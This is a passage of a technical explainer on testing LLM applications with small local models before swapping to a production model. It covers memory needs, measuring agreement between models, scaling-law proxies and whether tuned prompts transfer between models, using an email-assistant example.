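# Small Local Models as Stand-ins for Production Models, and the Testing a Model Swap Needs

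## Why developers use small local models, and what changes in a swap

A small local model is a language model of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters that runs on a developer's own machine. Many developers build and test an application on one, then release it on a production model, which serves real users and is usually larger and often available only through a provider's interface. A model swap replaces only the model behind an application. The swap can be a one-line change, but it is hard to work out which earlier test results still hold.

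Suppose a developer spends a few weeks building an email assistant on a laptop, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The assistant reads incoming messages, checks the user's calendar, and drafts and sends replies. By the end, it passes all sixty of the developer's email tests. The developer then changes one setting to send requests to a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) and releases the assistant without rerunning the tests on the new model. The small model served as a stand-in, a model that takes the production model's place in tests on the assumption that its results carry over. Whether they do depends mostly on how the two models behave.

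### What happens when an email arrives

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. The model uses these weights to compute, from a sequence of tokens, a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

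Sampling is how the software picks each token. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often less likely tokens are chosen. If the choice is random, the same email can get different replies on different runs, so one passing result on a test email is weaker evidence than it looks.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing: the developer's standing instructions, the email, earlier messages, and descriptions of the tools. The tool descriptions matter because a model can only produce text and cannot open a calendar itself. When an email asks for a meeting on Thursday at three, the model has to write a tool call, a short request that names a function and its arguments in a fixed format, typically JSON (a plain-text notation for structured data). The application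 parses the request, runs the calendar lookup, and adds the result to the prompt. The model then runs again and writes either another tool call or the reply.

This loop can break in two ways. If the model puts the date in the wrong format, the parser throws an error and the developer finds out at once. If the model never asks for the calendar, there is no error, and the email can offer a slot that is already taken.

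### How much memory a model needs

The reason for choosing 8 billion parameters, and not 70 or 700, is memory. All the weights have to fit in it, and the sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Most models use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so Hugging Face's *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory* gives a rule of thumb of 2 GB of memory per billion parameters. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which shrinks the model and can also change its answers.

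| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

An ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with room left for a browser and an editor. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits does not fit even on an H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB (Harvard Edge, *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?*, 2026).

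The rule is reasonably accurate in practice. It predicts 18 GB for Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen research lab, and the actual download is 19.3 GB. For a model with 15.5 billion parameters, Hugging Face measured peak memory of about 29 GB at 16 bits, 15 GB at 8 bits and 9.5 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is well above the 7.75 GB the rule predicts, so it is wise to allow some extra memory at that precision.

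The model needs working memory in addition to its weights. It stores intermediate results for every token in the sequence, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The hardware sheet *Llama 3.1 8B* lists a total of 7.23 GB for a 4-bit copy of Meta's model of that name with 8,000 tokens of context: 3.73 GB for the weights, 1 GB for the cache and 2.5 GB for the software that runs it. The cache grows with the length of the input. For the 70-billion-parameter version, MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* puts it at 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GB for one request of 128,000 tokens. A developer who tests the email assistant on ten years of someone's correspondence will probably run out of memory on a laptop before the model can process it all.

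### Which models these are in late 2026

Two current models, Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, are close to the 8-billion-parameter class. The "E4B" in Gemma's name refers to 4 billion "effective" parameters, but the model's memory figures imply that it stores about 7.5 billion.

Laptops can now run much more than that, though. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, June 2026) announced Google's 12-billion-parameter model for laptops. Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for a Mac or PC that can use tools (Oberoi, *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison, reviewing Qwen 3.8 27B, called 27 billion an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop. Inkling 2 Mini, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 GB (Constantin, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on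 a laptop and built a flight sim*, 2026). On December 4, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model for local use (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). The name indicates 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Using only some of the parameters for each token makes the model faster, but all of them still have to be in memory, as Google notes of its own Gemma model of this type.

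Among production models, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November 2026. Google's counterpart is Gemini 4. Companies sell access to models like these but keep the weights, so developers can't run them on their own laptops. A more powerful laptop can run a stronger local model, which narrows the gap with the production model but doesn't close it.

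### Why work locally at all

People usually give cost as their first reason for using small local models. In *Stop Paying OpenAI to Test Your Prompts*, Lawzava (2024) described running more than a thousand variations of a prompt in a month while building one data-extraction feature. This would have cost a few hundred dollars on GPT-4, then the leading model, but on a laptop the only cost was electricity. Most of the saving comes from the model being small rather than local. *Llama 3.1 8B* lists hosted access to that model at 2 cents per million input tokens, so a developer who only wants to save money could use a hosted small model instead of running one on a laptop.

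Privacy is a better reason to run the model on a laptop. Some of Lawzava's work involved data that could not go to an outside company, and a local model keeps such data in-house without paperwork. For the email assistant, a local model protects the test emails during development, but not users' emails after release, which go to the provider.

Speed is another reason, though the evidence for it is mixed. A local model has no network delay, queue or rate limit, and Lawzava could test a prompt change in under a second. But the laptop still has to generate the text. In *Frontier results, on device*, Nabors (2026) timed several models on the same summarizing task. The typical response time was about one second for a small Qwen model, three seconds for Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet, and eight seconds for a small Gemma running locally.

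Local models also work offline. Constantin reports that Thinking Machines Lab's researchers demonstrated this by having Inkling 2 Mini build a playable flight simulator on a MacBook in airplane mode. More ordinary uses are working during a provider's outage or at a secure site that allows no outside connection.

### Three ways to divide the work

Developers who accept these reasons still disagree about where the small model belongs.

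Lawzava's answer, in January 2024, was to develop on a local model and pay for the large one later. The setup used a 7-billion-parameter model and an environment variable that switched the application between local and remote. The developer would work on prompts, parsing, the interface and error handling locally, then run the same test cases on the production model and compare the outputs before merging a change. Docker's *Remocal and Minimum Viable Models* (2025) similarly recommends building on a laptop and adding cloud power when the work outgrows it, an approach it calls "remocal", for remote plus local. Docker sells tools for this, and it gives no source for its opening examples (a review classifier at $847 a month, a chatbot at $15,000). It also recommends staying with a hosted model in some cases, for instance when the task needs complex reasoning across many subjects, or when there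 are fewer than 1,000 requests a month and so hardly any money to save.

Nabors, who works at the evaluation company Arize, recommends the opposite approach of prototyping on the strongest model, then looking for the smallest one that suffices. Nabors developed the method with Google, whose own version is in web.dev's *Choose a small, efficient model* (2025). The developer first shows that the task is possible with a very capable model, then collects inputs with acceptable outputs, then tries candidates from the smallest up until one is good enough.

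Nabors's example was a feature that summarizes comment threads in a social media client. Claude Sonnet wrote good summaries in 2.9 seconds on average and cost about $0.22 for 14 tasks. Its outputs became the reference set of 28 examples. Among the small candidates, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters had the best balance of speed and accuracy. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt brought it to 92.9% on factual consistency, against a target of 95%. Extra code that checked references and cut overlong summaries brought its structural validity to 100%. Nabors attributed the remaining factual misses to a strict judge, another Claude model, and declared the feature a match for Sonnet. That may well be right, but each of the 28 examples is worth 3.6 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish a model that meets the target from one that falls slightly short.

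The third position is that tests should run on the model that will be released. Pan made this case in July 2026 in *You Test on the Cheap Model and Ship on the Expensive One*, criticizing the common practice of saving money by running the automatic tests for every code change on a small model while users get a frontier one. The results then describe a system that nobody is using. If someone edits the email assistant's prompt, the tests could reject a change that hurts the small model but works well on the large one, or pass a change that suits the small model but makes the large one worse for users.

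Pan and Lawzava disagree less than their titles suggest, since Lawzava also wanted a run on the production model before every merge. Pan objects to skipping that run and relying on the small model's result instead.

### The rule that development should match production

Pan's argument is based on an older rule of software engineering. *Dev/prod parity*, part of the Twelve-Factor App, a widely used set of guidelines for web applications, advises developers to keep development, staging (the rehearsal environment) and production as similar as possible. Its example is a developer who uses SQLite, a lightweight database, on a laptop and PostgreSQL, a heavier one, in production. Libraries called adapters let the same code work with both, but they don't remove every small incompatibility, so code that passed its tests can fail in production. The guideline therefore says that every environment should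 run the same type and version of each service.

Lawzava wrote that the development and production models can differ as long as they share an interface. This repeats the adapter argument, which is weaker for models than it was for databases. A query mostly means the same thing in two databases, and the exceptions cause the trouble, but no such shared meaning exists between two language models. The interface guarantees only that a request returns text, and that text can differ for every email. Pan treats the model as part of the environment rather than as a dependency, because all of the application's observed behaviour depends on it.

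The usual remedy, installing the production service locally, also fails. The Twelve-Factor App recommends that developers install PostgreSQL on their laptops, which is practical because PostgreSQL is free and easy to install, but nobody can install Claude Fable 5.2. For an application that uses a frontier model, the only way to get parity is to pay for calls to the production model, which is the expense the small model was meant to avoid. In practice, a team has to choose which tests are worth paying for.

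### What a swap changes

Moving the email assistant from the laptop model to the frontier model changes at least the following. Several of these items draw on Pan, who gives no measurements, so they are better read as things to check than as predictions about any particular pair of models.

- Abilities. Lawzava found 7-billion-parameter models weak at multi-step reasoning, long inputs, consistent formatting and subtle instructions. Most of this should improve. A forty-message thread that confused the small model may now come out right, and the code that the developer wrote to chop threads into pieces may start to do harm.
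- The reading of instructions. Frontier reasoning models tend to take a prompt more literally, according to Pan. If the prompt says to answer every message, the small model may have quietly ignored newsletters. The new one might write back to them.
- Refusals. Pan expects frontier models to refuse more readily. An email about a medicine dose or a debt dispute could get a reply from one model and a refusal from the other, and sixty test emails about meetings would never show it.
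- Output format. Some models wrap JSON in extra formatting marks and some do not. A parser that the developer wrote around one model's habit can fail on the first message from another.
- Tool use. Small models often fail to recognize that they need a tool, Pan writes, even when they can call it correctly. A model that does recognize it will make more calls, and may spend a different number of them on the same email.
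- Cost. The laptop charged nothing per email. At the rate in Nabors's example, about 1.6 cents per task, a thousand users with fifty emails a day would cost roughly $790 a day, and that is with one task per email.
- Exposure to attack. Anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the assistant, including text that tries to make the model follow the sender's instructions instead of its task (prompt injection). A larger model does not remove this weakness, and one that can carry out longer chains of tool calls for its user can also carry them out for an attacker.

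## Deciding what can be tested on the small model

When the email assistant fails a test, either the developer's code mishandled a good reply or the model wrote a bad one. A small local model is good enough to find bugs in the code. It can stand in for the production model's judgement only if someone has measured how often the two models agree.

### The code around the model

Much of the code can be tested without any language model. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from software engineering and replace the model with a mock, which is code that accepts the same requests and returns replies the tester wrote in advance. The application records a trace of what it does with each reply, and the test compares that trace with what should have happened.

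For the email assistant, the tester might script a reply that asks for the calendar on Thursday at three, then check that the application looks up the right day and adds the result to the prompt. Another script gives the date in the wrong format, to see whether the application asks again or crashes. A third sends nothing for sixty seconds. It might take hundreds of runs to get any one of these from a real model, and Kohl and colleagues mention this trial and error as a reason for using mocks.

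Pydantic's *Unit testing*, a guide to a Python library for building agents, recommends ready-made mocks for testing tools, output validation and failure handling, but warns that these tests don't show whether the model's answers are good. Pydantic also has a setting that blocks requests to real models, which prevents accidental charges. Temporal, which makes software for running long workflows, supplies a fake model that returns scripted text or tool calls.

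A small model is useful here because it makes mistakes that nobody thought to script. It might put a chatty sentence before the JSON, leave out a bracket or make the same call four times. The formatting mistakes are quite useful for testing a parser.

| What the test checks | Scripted reply | Small local model | What to check on the production model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing of replies and tool calls | Yes | Yes, including errors nobody scripted | Its own formatting habits |
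| Retries and timeouts | Yes, with a scripted error or delay | Poorly: it has no provider queue or rate limit | The provider's actual errors and limits |
| Streaming (showing a reply as it arrives) | Yes | Yes | How the provider splits up a reply |
| Permissions | Yes, with a scripted forbidden call | Only if it happens to attempt one | How often it attempts one |
| Logging | Yes | Yes | Fields that only the provider returns |
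| Accuracy | No | Only if agreement has been measured | Enough of the same cases to measure agreement |
| Tool choice | No | Only if agreement has been measured | The same, counting calls it should have made and didn't |
| Refusals | No | Only if agreement has been measured | The same, with sensitive but legitimate emails |
| Resistance to attack | No | Only if agreement has been measured | The attacks themselves, since some work on one model and not another |

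Permissions are the easiest row to get wrong. If the assistant must never forward mail outside the company, the code should block any call that would do so, whatever the model outputs. A small model may never attempt such a call, and then the test passes even if the developer forgot to write the check. A scripted reply can include the forbidden call in every test, so the missing check is caught.

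### Measuring agreement on 200 cases

Suppose the developer expands the email tests from sixty to 200 and runs all of them on both models.

| | Production model passes | Production model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model passes | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Small model fails | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The models agree on 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%. That sounds good, but two models that both pass most tests will agree often even if their failures have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

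kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The small model passes 75% of cases and the production model passes 85%. By chance, both would pass 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases and both would fail 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75%, so the expected agreement is 67.5%. With an observed agreement of 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.675) ÷ (1 − 0.675), or about 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters more as models improve, because two unrelated models that each pass 95% of the tests would agree on about 90% of them.

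For a developer, the counts are more useful than kappa. The small model catches 20 of the 30 production failures, misses 10, and raises 30 false alarms. The false alarms do some damage, because the developer will probably try to fix them by adding instructions the production model doesn't need to the prompt it has to work with.

The two pass rates alone would not have revealed any of this. With the same totals of 150 and 170, the small model could have caught all 30 production failures or none of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship:

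P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With failure rates of 25% and 15%, uncorrelated failures would overlap in 7 or 8 of the 200 cases. The overlap of 20 in the example implies a ρ of about 0.40.

That may be optimistic. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true, and found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. If ρ were 0.25 in the email example, the small model would catch only about 15 of the 30 failures. Judging claims is a different task from answering email, so this is a rough guide. The researchers were studying models that check each other's work, where correlated errors are bad because both models miss the same mistake. A stand-in, by contrast, needs its errors to be correlated with the production model's.

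Two models that fail on the same input may also fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An email can go wrong in many more ways than a benchmark answer, so some of the 20 shared failures probably have different causes. In those cases, fixing the small model's failure would not fix the production model's.

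Thirty failures is also a small sample, so the catch rate of 20 in 30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 81%. The developer can't yet tell whether testing on the small model catches half the failures or four-fifths of them.

The small model could still help decide what to run first. In the example, it fails 50 cases, and 40% of those also fail on the production model, compared with 7% of the cases it passes. Running only those 50 on the production model would find two-thirds of the production failures for a quarter of the cost. But the developer knows this only because they ran all 200 cases on both models.

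### How closely the models agree in published tests

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of stand-ins. The researchers, at Meta, examined when an open model, whose weights anyone can inspect, can be used to explain the behaviour of a closed one. They compared eleven models: four Llamas with at least 8 billion parameters, four Qwens with 0.5 to 14 billion, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

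Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. Instead of only recording the answer, they looked at the probabilities each model gave to "true" and "false" and calculated the log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

A large positive number means the model strongly favours "true", a large negative number means it strongly favours "false", and zero means it favours neither. The researchers then defined two kinds of agreement, both as squared correlations (r²), which range from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect linear relationship).

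- Prediction fidelity is r² between the two models' log-odds over all the questions. It measures whether they lean the same way, and by proportionate amounts.
- Attribution fidelity is r² between the changes in log-odds when the researchers delete one sentence of the prompt. It measures whether the same sentences matter to both models.

Across all 55 model pairs, the median was 0.718 for prediction and 0.451 for attribution. For pairs with one open and one closed model, which is the developer's situation, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404.

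The pair closest to the email assistant's case is Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, with a prediction fidelity of 0.66. Much of that comes from both models answering correctly. Both give high log-odds to questions whose correct answer is "true", so those questions form one cluster, and questions whose correct answer is "false" form another. Two clusters far apart produce a high correlation even if the models' log-odds are only weakly related within each one. When the researchers analyzed each cluster separately, r² fell to 0.42 in one and 0.35 in the other.

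The same thing happened across all pairs. When the correct answer was held fixed, median prediction fidelity fell from 0.718 to 0.498 on the "true" questions and 0.407 on the "false" ones, while attribution fidelity hardly changed (0.428 and 0.429). On questions both models got right, prediction fidelity fell to about 0.2 within each group. This undercuts the paper's catchier summary, that models agree on the answer but disagree on the reasons. With the correct answer held fixed, they agree about equally, and only moderately, on both.

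The 0.451 for attribution reflects a real effect. Shuffling the data while keeping only each sentence's role in the prompt and the models' answers lowered it to 0.175, while repeat runs showed that noise alone would still leave it at 0.913 or higher. But BoolQ was one of the benchmarks with higher scores. On WinoGrande, where the model fills a blank with one of two options, the medians were 0.224 and 0.152.

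Chlenski and colleagues also tried the small Llama as a guide to six hosted models, measuring how often both relied most on the same sentence of the passage. On the third of questions where Llama's answer depended most heavily on one sentence, they matched 70–84% of the time, compared with just under 30% by chance. On the rest, they matched 42–48% of the time. Agreement was poor in the cases where a developer would most want a guide. In the same test with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, when the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two picked the same sentence only 40–49% of the time, even on the questions where Qwen was usually a good guide. So when a small model gets an email right and the production model gets it wrong, the small model is not much help in working out why.

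The study covers only tasks with a short list of possible answers, whereas the email assistant writes whole replies and makes chains of tool calls. Its models are also old by late 2026, and the researchers had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family because those models don't give users token probabilities. Newer pairs may agree more, since *Correlated Errors* found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. A developer can check this with the pass-or-fail table above, which needs only the models' outputs.

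### Why laboratories can predict large models from small ones

AI laboratories use small models to predict large ones, with some success. This doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can predict a frontier model, because the laboratories are doing something different.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use the term "proxy model" for a model that follows the same training recipe as the large one but uses far less compute. The recipe includes the architecture, the training data and the settings of the training run. The laboratory trains a series of these proxies in increasing sizes and measures each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data. It then fits a curve to the results. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual form:

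L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

L is the loss, p the number of parameters and d the amount of training data. The Greek letters are constants that the laboratory estimates from the small runs. One of them, ε, is the loss that would remain however large the model became. To forecast a large model's loss, the laboratory puts that model's values of p and d into the formula. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance accurately from proxies that used a thousandth of the compute.

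Loss can in turn predict abilities, at least when one team controls the whole setup. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained using several methods of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark performance.

The developer with a downloaded 8-billion-parameter model has none of this. Another company trained the model on other data, then trained it further in its own way to follow instructions, refuse requests and use tools. The developer also has only one small model, and a curve can't be fitted through one point. A small model from the production model's own family may not be a much better stand-in. Chlenski and colleagues found that median prediction fidelity on BoolQ was about the same within families (0.710) as across them (0.726), and that attribution was only slightly better within families.

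Laboratories also make these forecasts to estimate the large model's loss or average score, not its result on each test. Even a perfect forecast that the production model will pass 85% of the 200 email tests would not show which 30 it will fail.

The laboratories' own forecasts often go wrong, especially forecasts of abilities rather than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell as training went on, while larger models improved steadily. To predict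 the performance of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, they had to replace the small model's accuracy with the probability it assigned to the steps of a frontier model's worked solution.

Small details of training can also reverse a result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a small model to compare two versions of a training dataset. Slightly raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, reversed which version performed better. With a very low learning rate, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets closely matched a larger model's, with a rank correlation above 0.95.

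*Small-Scale Experiments* gives more hope for forecasts of loss, and found that the curves hold even for models of 4 million parameters. But the curves became accurate only after the researchers tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With 4 combinations there was no visible curve, and even with good tuning, small errors grew when the researchers extended the curve to larger models. So more careful training can fix some of these failures, but that doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

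König and colleagues add that experiments on small models alone can never show that their results hold at larger scale. Someone has to check by running the large model. For a laboratory, this can mean an enormously expensive training run, but for the email assistant it means paying to run the large model on 200 emails.

### Testing whether edits carry over

Most days, the developer wants to know whether the latest prompt edit made the assistant better or worse. Testing on a small model could give the right answer even if the model is wrong about many individual emails, or the wrong answer even if it agrees with the production model on most of them.

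Training research has a measure that fits this problem. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, describe a laboratory choosing between two datasets. It trains a small model on each and sees which scores higher. "Decision accuracy" is the share of such comparisons in which two large models, trained on the same two datasets, come out in the same order. For the email assistant, two versions of the prompt take the place of the two datasets:

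1. Collect twenty or thirty past edits, including ones the developer tried and dropped.
2. Run the assistant before and after each edit, on both models, with the same test cases.
3. Record whether each model's pass rate rose or fell. Set aside edits whose effect is too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs.
4. Count how often the two models moved in the same direction.

The dropped edits matter because the version history is a biased sample. If the developer has been working on the small model, the history contains mostly edits that helped the small model. Edits that hurt it but would have helped the production model are missing.

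Suppose 24 edits had a clear effect on both models:

| | Production model improves | Production model gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Small model improves | 14 | 5 |
| Small model gets worse | 2 | 3 |

The models agree on 17 of the 24 edits, or 71%. But the production model improved with 16 of them, so a developer who approved every edit without testing would have been right 67% of the time. Testing on the small model caught only 3 of the 8 harmful edits, so in this example it is nearly useless for approving changes, though 71% agreement might have looked acceptable.

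Edits with small effects are the hardest to judge. Heineman and colleagues found that decision accuracy was higher on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal (how far apart the models' scores are) to noise (how much one model's score varies during training), with a correlation of 0.79. A change of two or three emails out of 200 is weak evidence of the edit's effect on either model. More test cases help, and so does a score finer than pass or fail.

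The published evidence gives little reason to expect a prompt edit to affect different models in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues gave their eleven models 400 problems about whether one statement follows from another, then replaced the system prompt (the standing instructions) with each of ten alternatives. Under the new prompts, the models' answers agreed moderately well, with a mean r² of 0.480, but the shifts caused by changing the prompt hardly agreed at all, with a mean r² of 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, had an r² of only 0.095 on the shifts, compared with 0.84 on their answers.

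Some of this could be an artefact of missing data. On this benchmark, the hosted models often omitted the probability of one of the possible answers, and the researchers filled the gaps with a low value, which can distort the shifts. But the Qwen models ran locally with no gaps, and their shifts agreed no better (below 0.08).

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives a more concrete example, though with older models. Changing the forms of words in a summarization prompt improved the performance of Command R+, a large model, by 23.6%. The same kind of change made Llama 3 8B 16.4% worse and Gemma 7B 16.1% worse. A developer testing on either small model would have rejected an edit that helped the large one.

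*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) offers some evidence that models respond alike to prompt edits. It ran six models on edited prompts and found that usually all six passed or all six failed. However, they could agree because a task was easy or hard for all of them, so this does not show that the edit changed their results in the same direction.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) shows how large that difference can be, although it compares wordings of a prompt rather than models. The effects under one wording correlated with those under another at 0.97 to 0.99, but the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 after the researchers subtracted the average effect that the wordings shared. The developer can run a similar check by comparing the small model's record with the record that approving everything would produce, as in the example of 24 edits.

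A good result also goes out of date, because providers change hosted models. Chlenski and colleagues repeated their BoolQ measurements about two months later. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in all five repeats, but its responses to deleted sentences correlated with the original ones at only 0.925. The local models reproduced their original results exactly. A developer who relies on the small model to screen edits should therefore repeat the edit test periodically, even if nothing on the laptop has changed.

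## Moving prompts from the small model to the large one

By the time of the swap, the developer has probably spent weeks adjusting the email assistant's prompt until it worked well with the small model. They can move that prompt to the production model unchanged, or start again from a plain description of the job. The tuned prompt is usually the better starting point, but it tends to do worse than a prompt tuned on the production model, and occasionally worse than the plain description.

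### What a tuned prompt contains

Suppose the assistant's prompt looks like this:

1. You answer email for Dana Ortiz, who runs a landscaping firm.
2. Site visits last 45 minutes and never start before ten.
3. Never agree to a price. Say that Dana will call.
4. Answer every message.
5. Reply in JSON, in the format below.
6. IMPORTANT: no text before the JSON. No text after the JSON. JSON ONLY.
7. First list every date in the email and its day of the week.
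8. Always check the calendar before you reply.
9. Follow these six examples. (All six are requests for site visits.)

Lines 1 to 3 are facts about the job that no model could guess, so every model needs them. Line 5 is also a fact, because the parser expects JSON whichever model writes it. Lines 6 and 7 are workarounds that the developer added because the small model kept writing a chatty sentence before the JSON and confusing one Thursday with another. As a rough test, a competent new human assistant would need to be told the facts but not the workarounds.

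The other lines are harder to sort. Line 4 is a mistake that nobody noticed, because the small model ignored newsletters anyway. Line 8 could be a workaround or a real rule of the job. The examples in line 9 might be padding or might contain facts the developer never wrote down anywhere else.

Extra examples can also lower accuracy. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) tested several optimizers, which are programs that revise a prompt, test it and keep the improvements. One that only adds worked examples cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on chess puzzles from 31.7% to 23.2%.

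### How well tuned prompts travel

The early evidence was discouraging. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Lu and colleagues ranked different orderings of the examples in a prompt. The rankings on a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model had a correlation of only 0.05. But an ordering contains no information about the task, so little in it could carry over.

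Newer studies move whole prompts between models, with mixed results. Lesort and colleagues tuned a prompt for each of eight models, then gave seven of the prompts, unchanged, to the other seven models (tuning hadn't improved the eighth model's starting prompt). Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. Only four of the eight models got a statistically significant gain from another model's prompt. On a different task, Chlenski and colleagues found an average loss of 1.4% when they moved system prompts between eleven models.

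A prompt tuned on one model can beat a plain prompt on another and still miss most of the possible gain. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks, then ran them on two other models. It also tuned prompts directly on one of those two, GPT-4.1. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt moved from DeepSeek-V3 | Prompt tuned on this model |
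|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | – | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.9% | 85.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

Prompts moved to GPT-4.1 achieved about 30% of the gain from tuning prompts directly on GPT-4.1. Much of the shortfall came from one task, naming the shape that drawing code produces, where the moved prompt scored 52% and the prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 scored 94.5%. On another task, the moved prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 87% to 82.5%.

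Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM got much better results in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026), the study closest to the developer's situation. Their optimizer uses a cheap model to answer the test cases and a strong model to read the failures and edit the prompt. The researchers then moved the finished prompt to a more expensive model and compared it with a prompt tuned entirely on that model. The moved prompt did as well or better in 36 of 48 comparisons, with an average advantage of 2.8%, and it never fell more than about 6% short. One of the cheap models was Qwen3-8B, which the researchers ran on a shared internal server instead of paying a provider. This brought the cost of each tuning run below $2, not counting the hardware.

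Some of those 36 results are less impressive than they sound. On the mathematics benchmark, the untuned starting prompt came within 1 to 4 points of every tuned prompt, so there was hardly anything to lose in the move. The comparison also favoured the moved prompts, because a strong model had edited them, while the expensive model had to edit its own. Oved and colleagues separated the two effects on a test of instruction following, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model that would use the prompt:

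| Model answering the test cases | Model editing the prompt | Score on Haiku 4.5 | Cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | $1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.6% | $3.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | $22.17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.0% | $28.52 |

With Sonnet as the editor in both cases, tuning on Haiku itself was only 1.4 points better and cost nine times as much. With the weaker editor, the gap was 7.6 points. So a small model can be good enough for trying out prompts, as long as a more capable model writes them. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) similarly found that prompts written by Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo were less effective than those from larger models, and sometimes made other models perform worse.

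### Why the results differ

How well a prompt transfers may depend on how much it spells out. In the chess study, the prompt that most improved the model it was tuned for, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, hurt five of the seven others. The optimizer that worked best for Flash Lite wrote short prompts that were about 78% worked examples. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a weak player that solved 7% of the puzzles, helped all seven other models. The method that worked best for Jev wrote longer prompts full of explicit chess advice.

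Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, show what happens when a prompt spells out too little. Their prompt contained a long worked example of turning programming requests into logical formulas. They shortened it with delta debugging, a software testing method that deletes a chunk, reruns the test, and restores the chunk if the result changes, then repeats this with smaller chunks until it can remove nothing more. They did this for each of six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and tried each shortened prompt on the other five.

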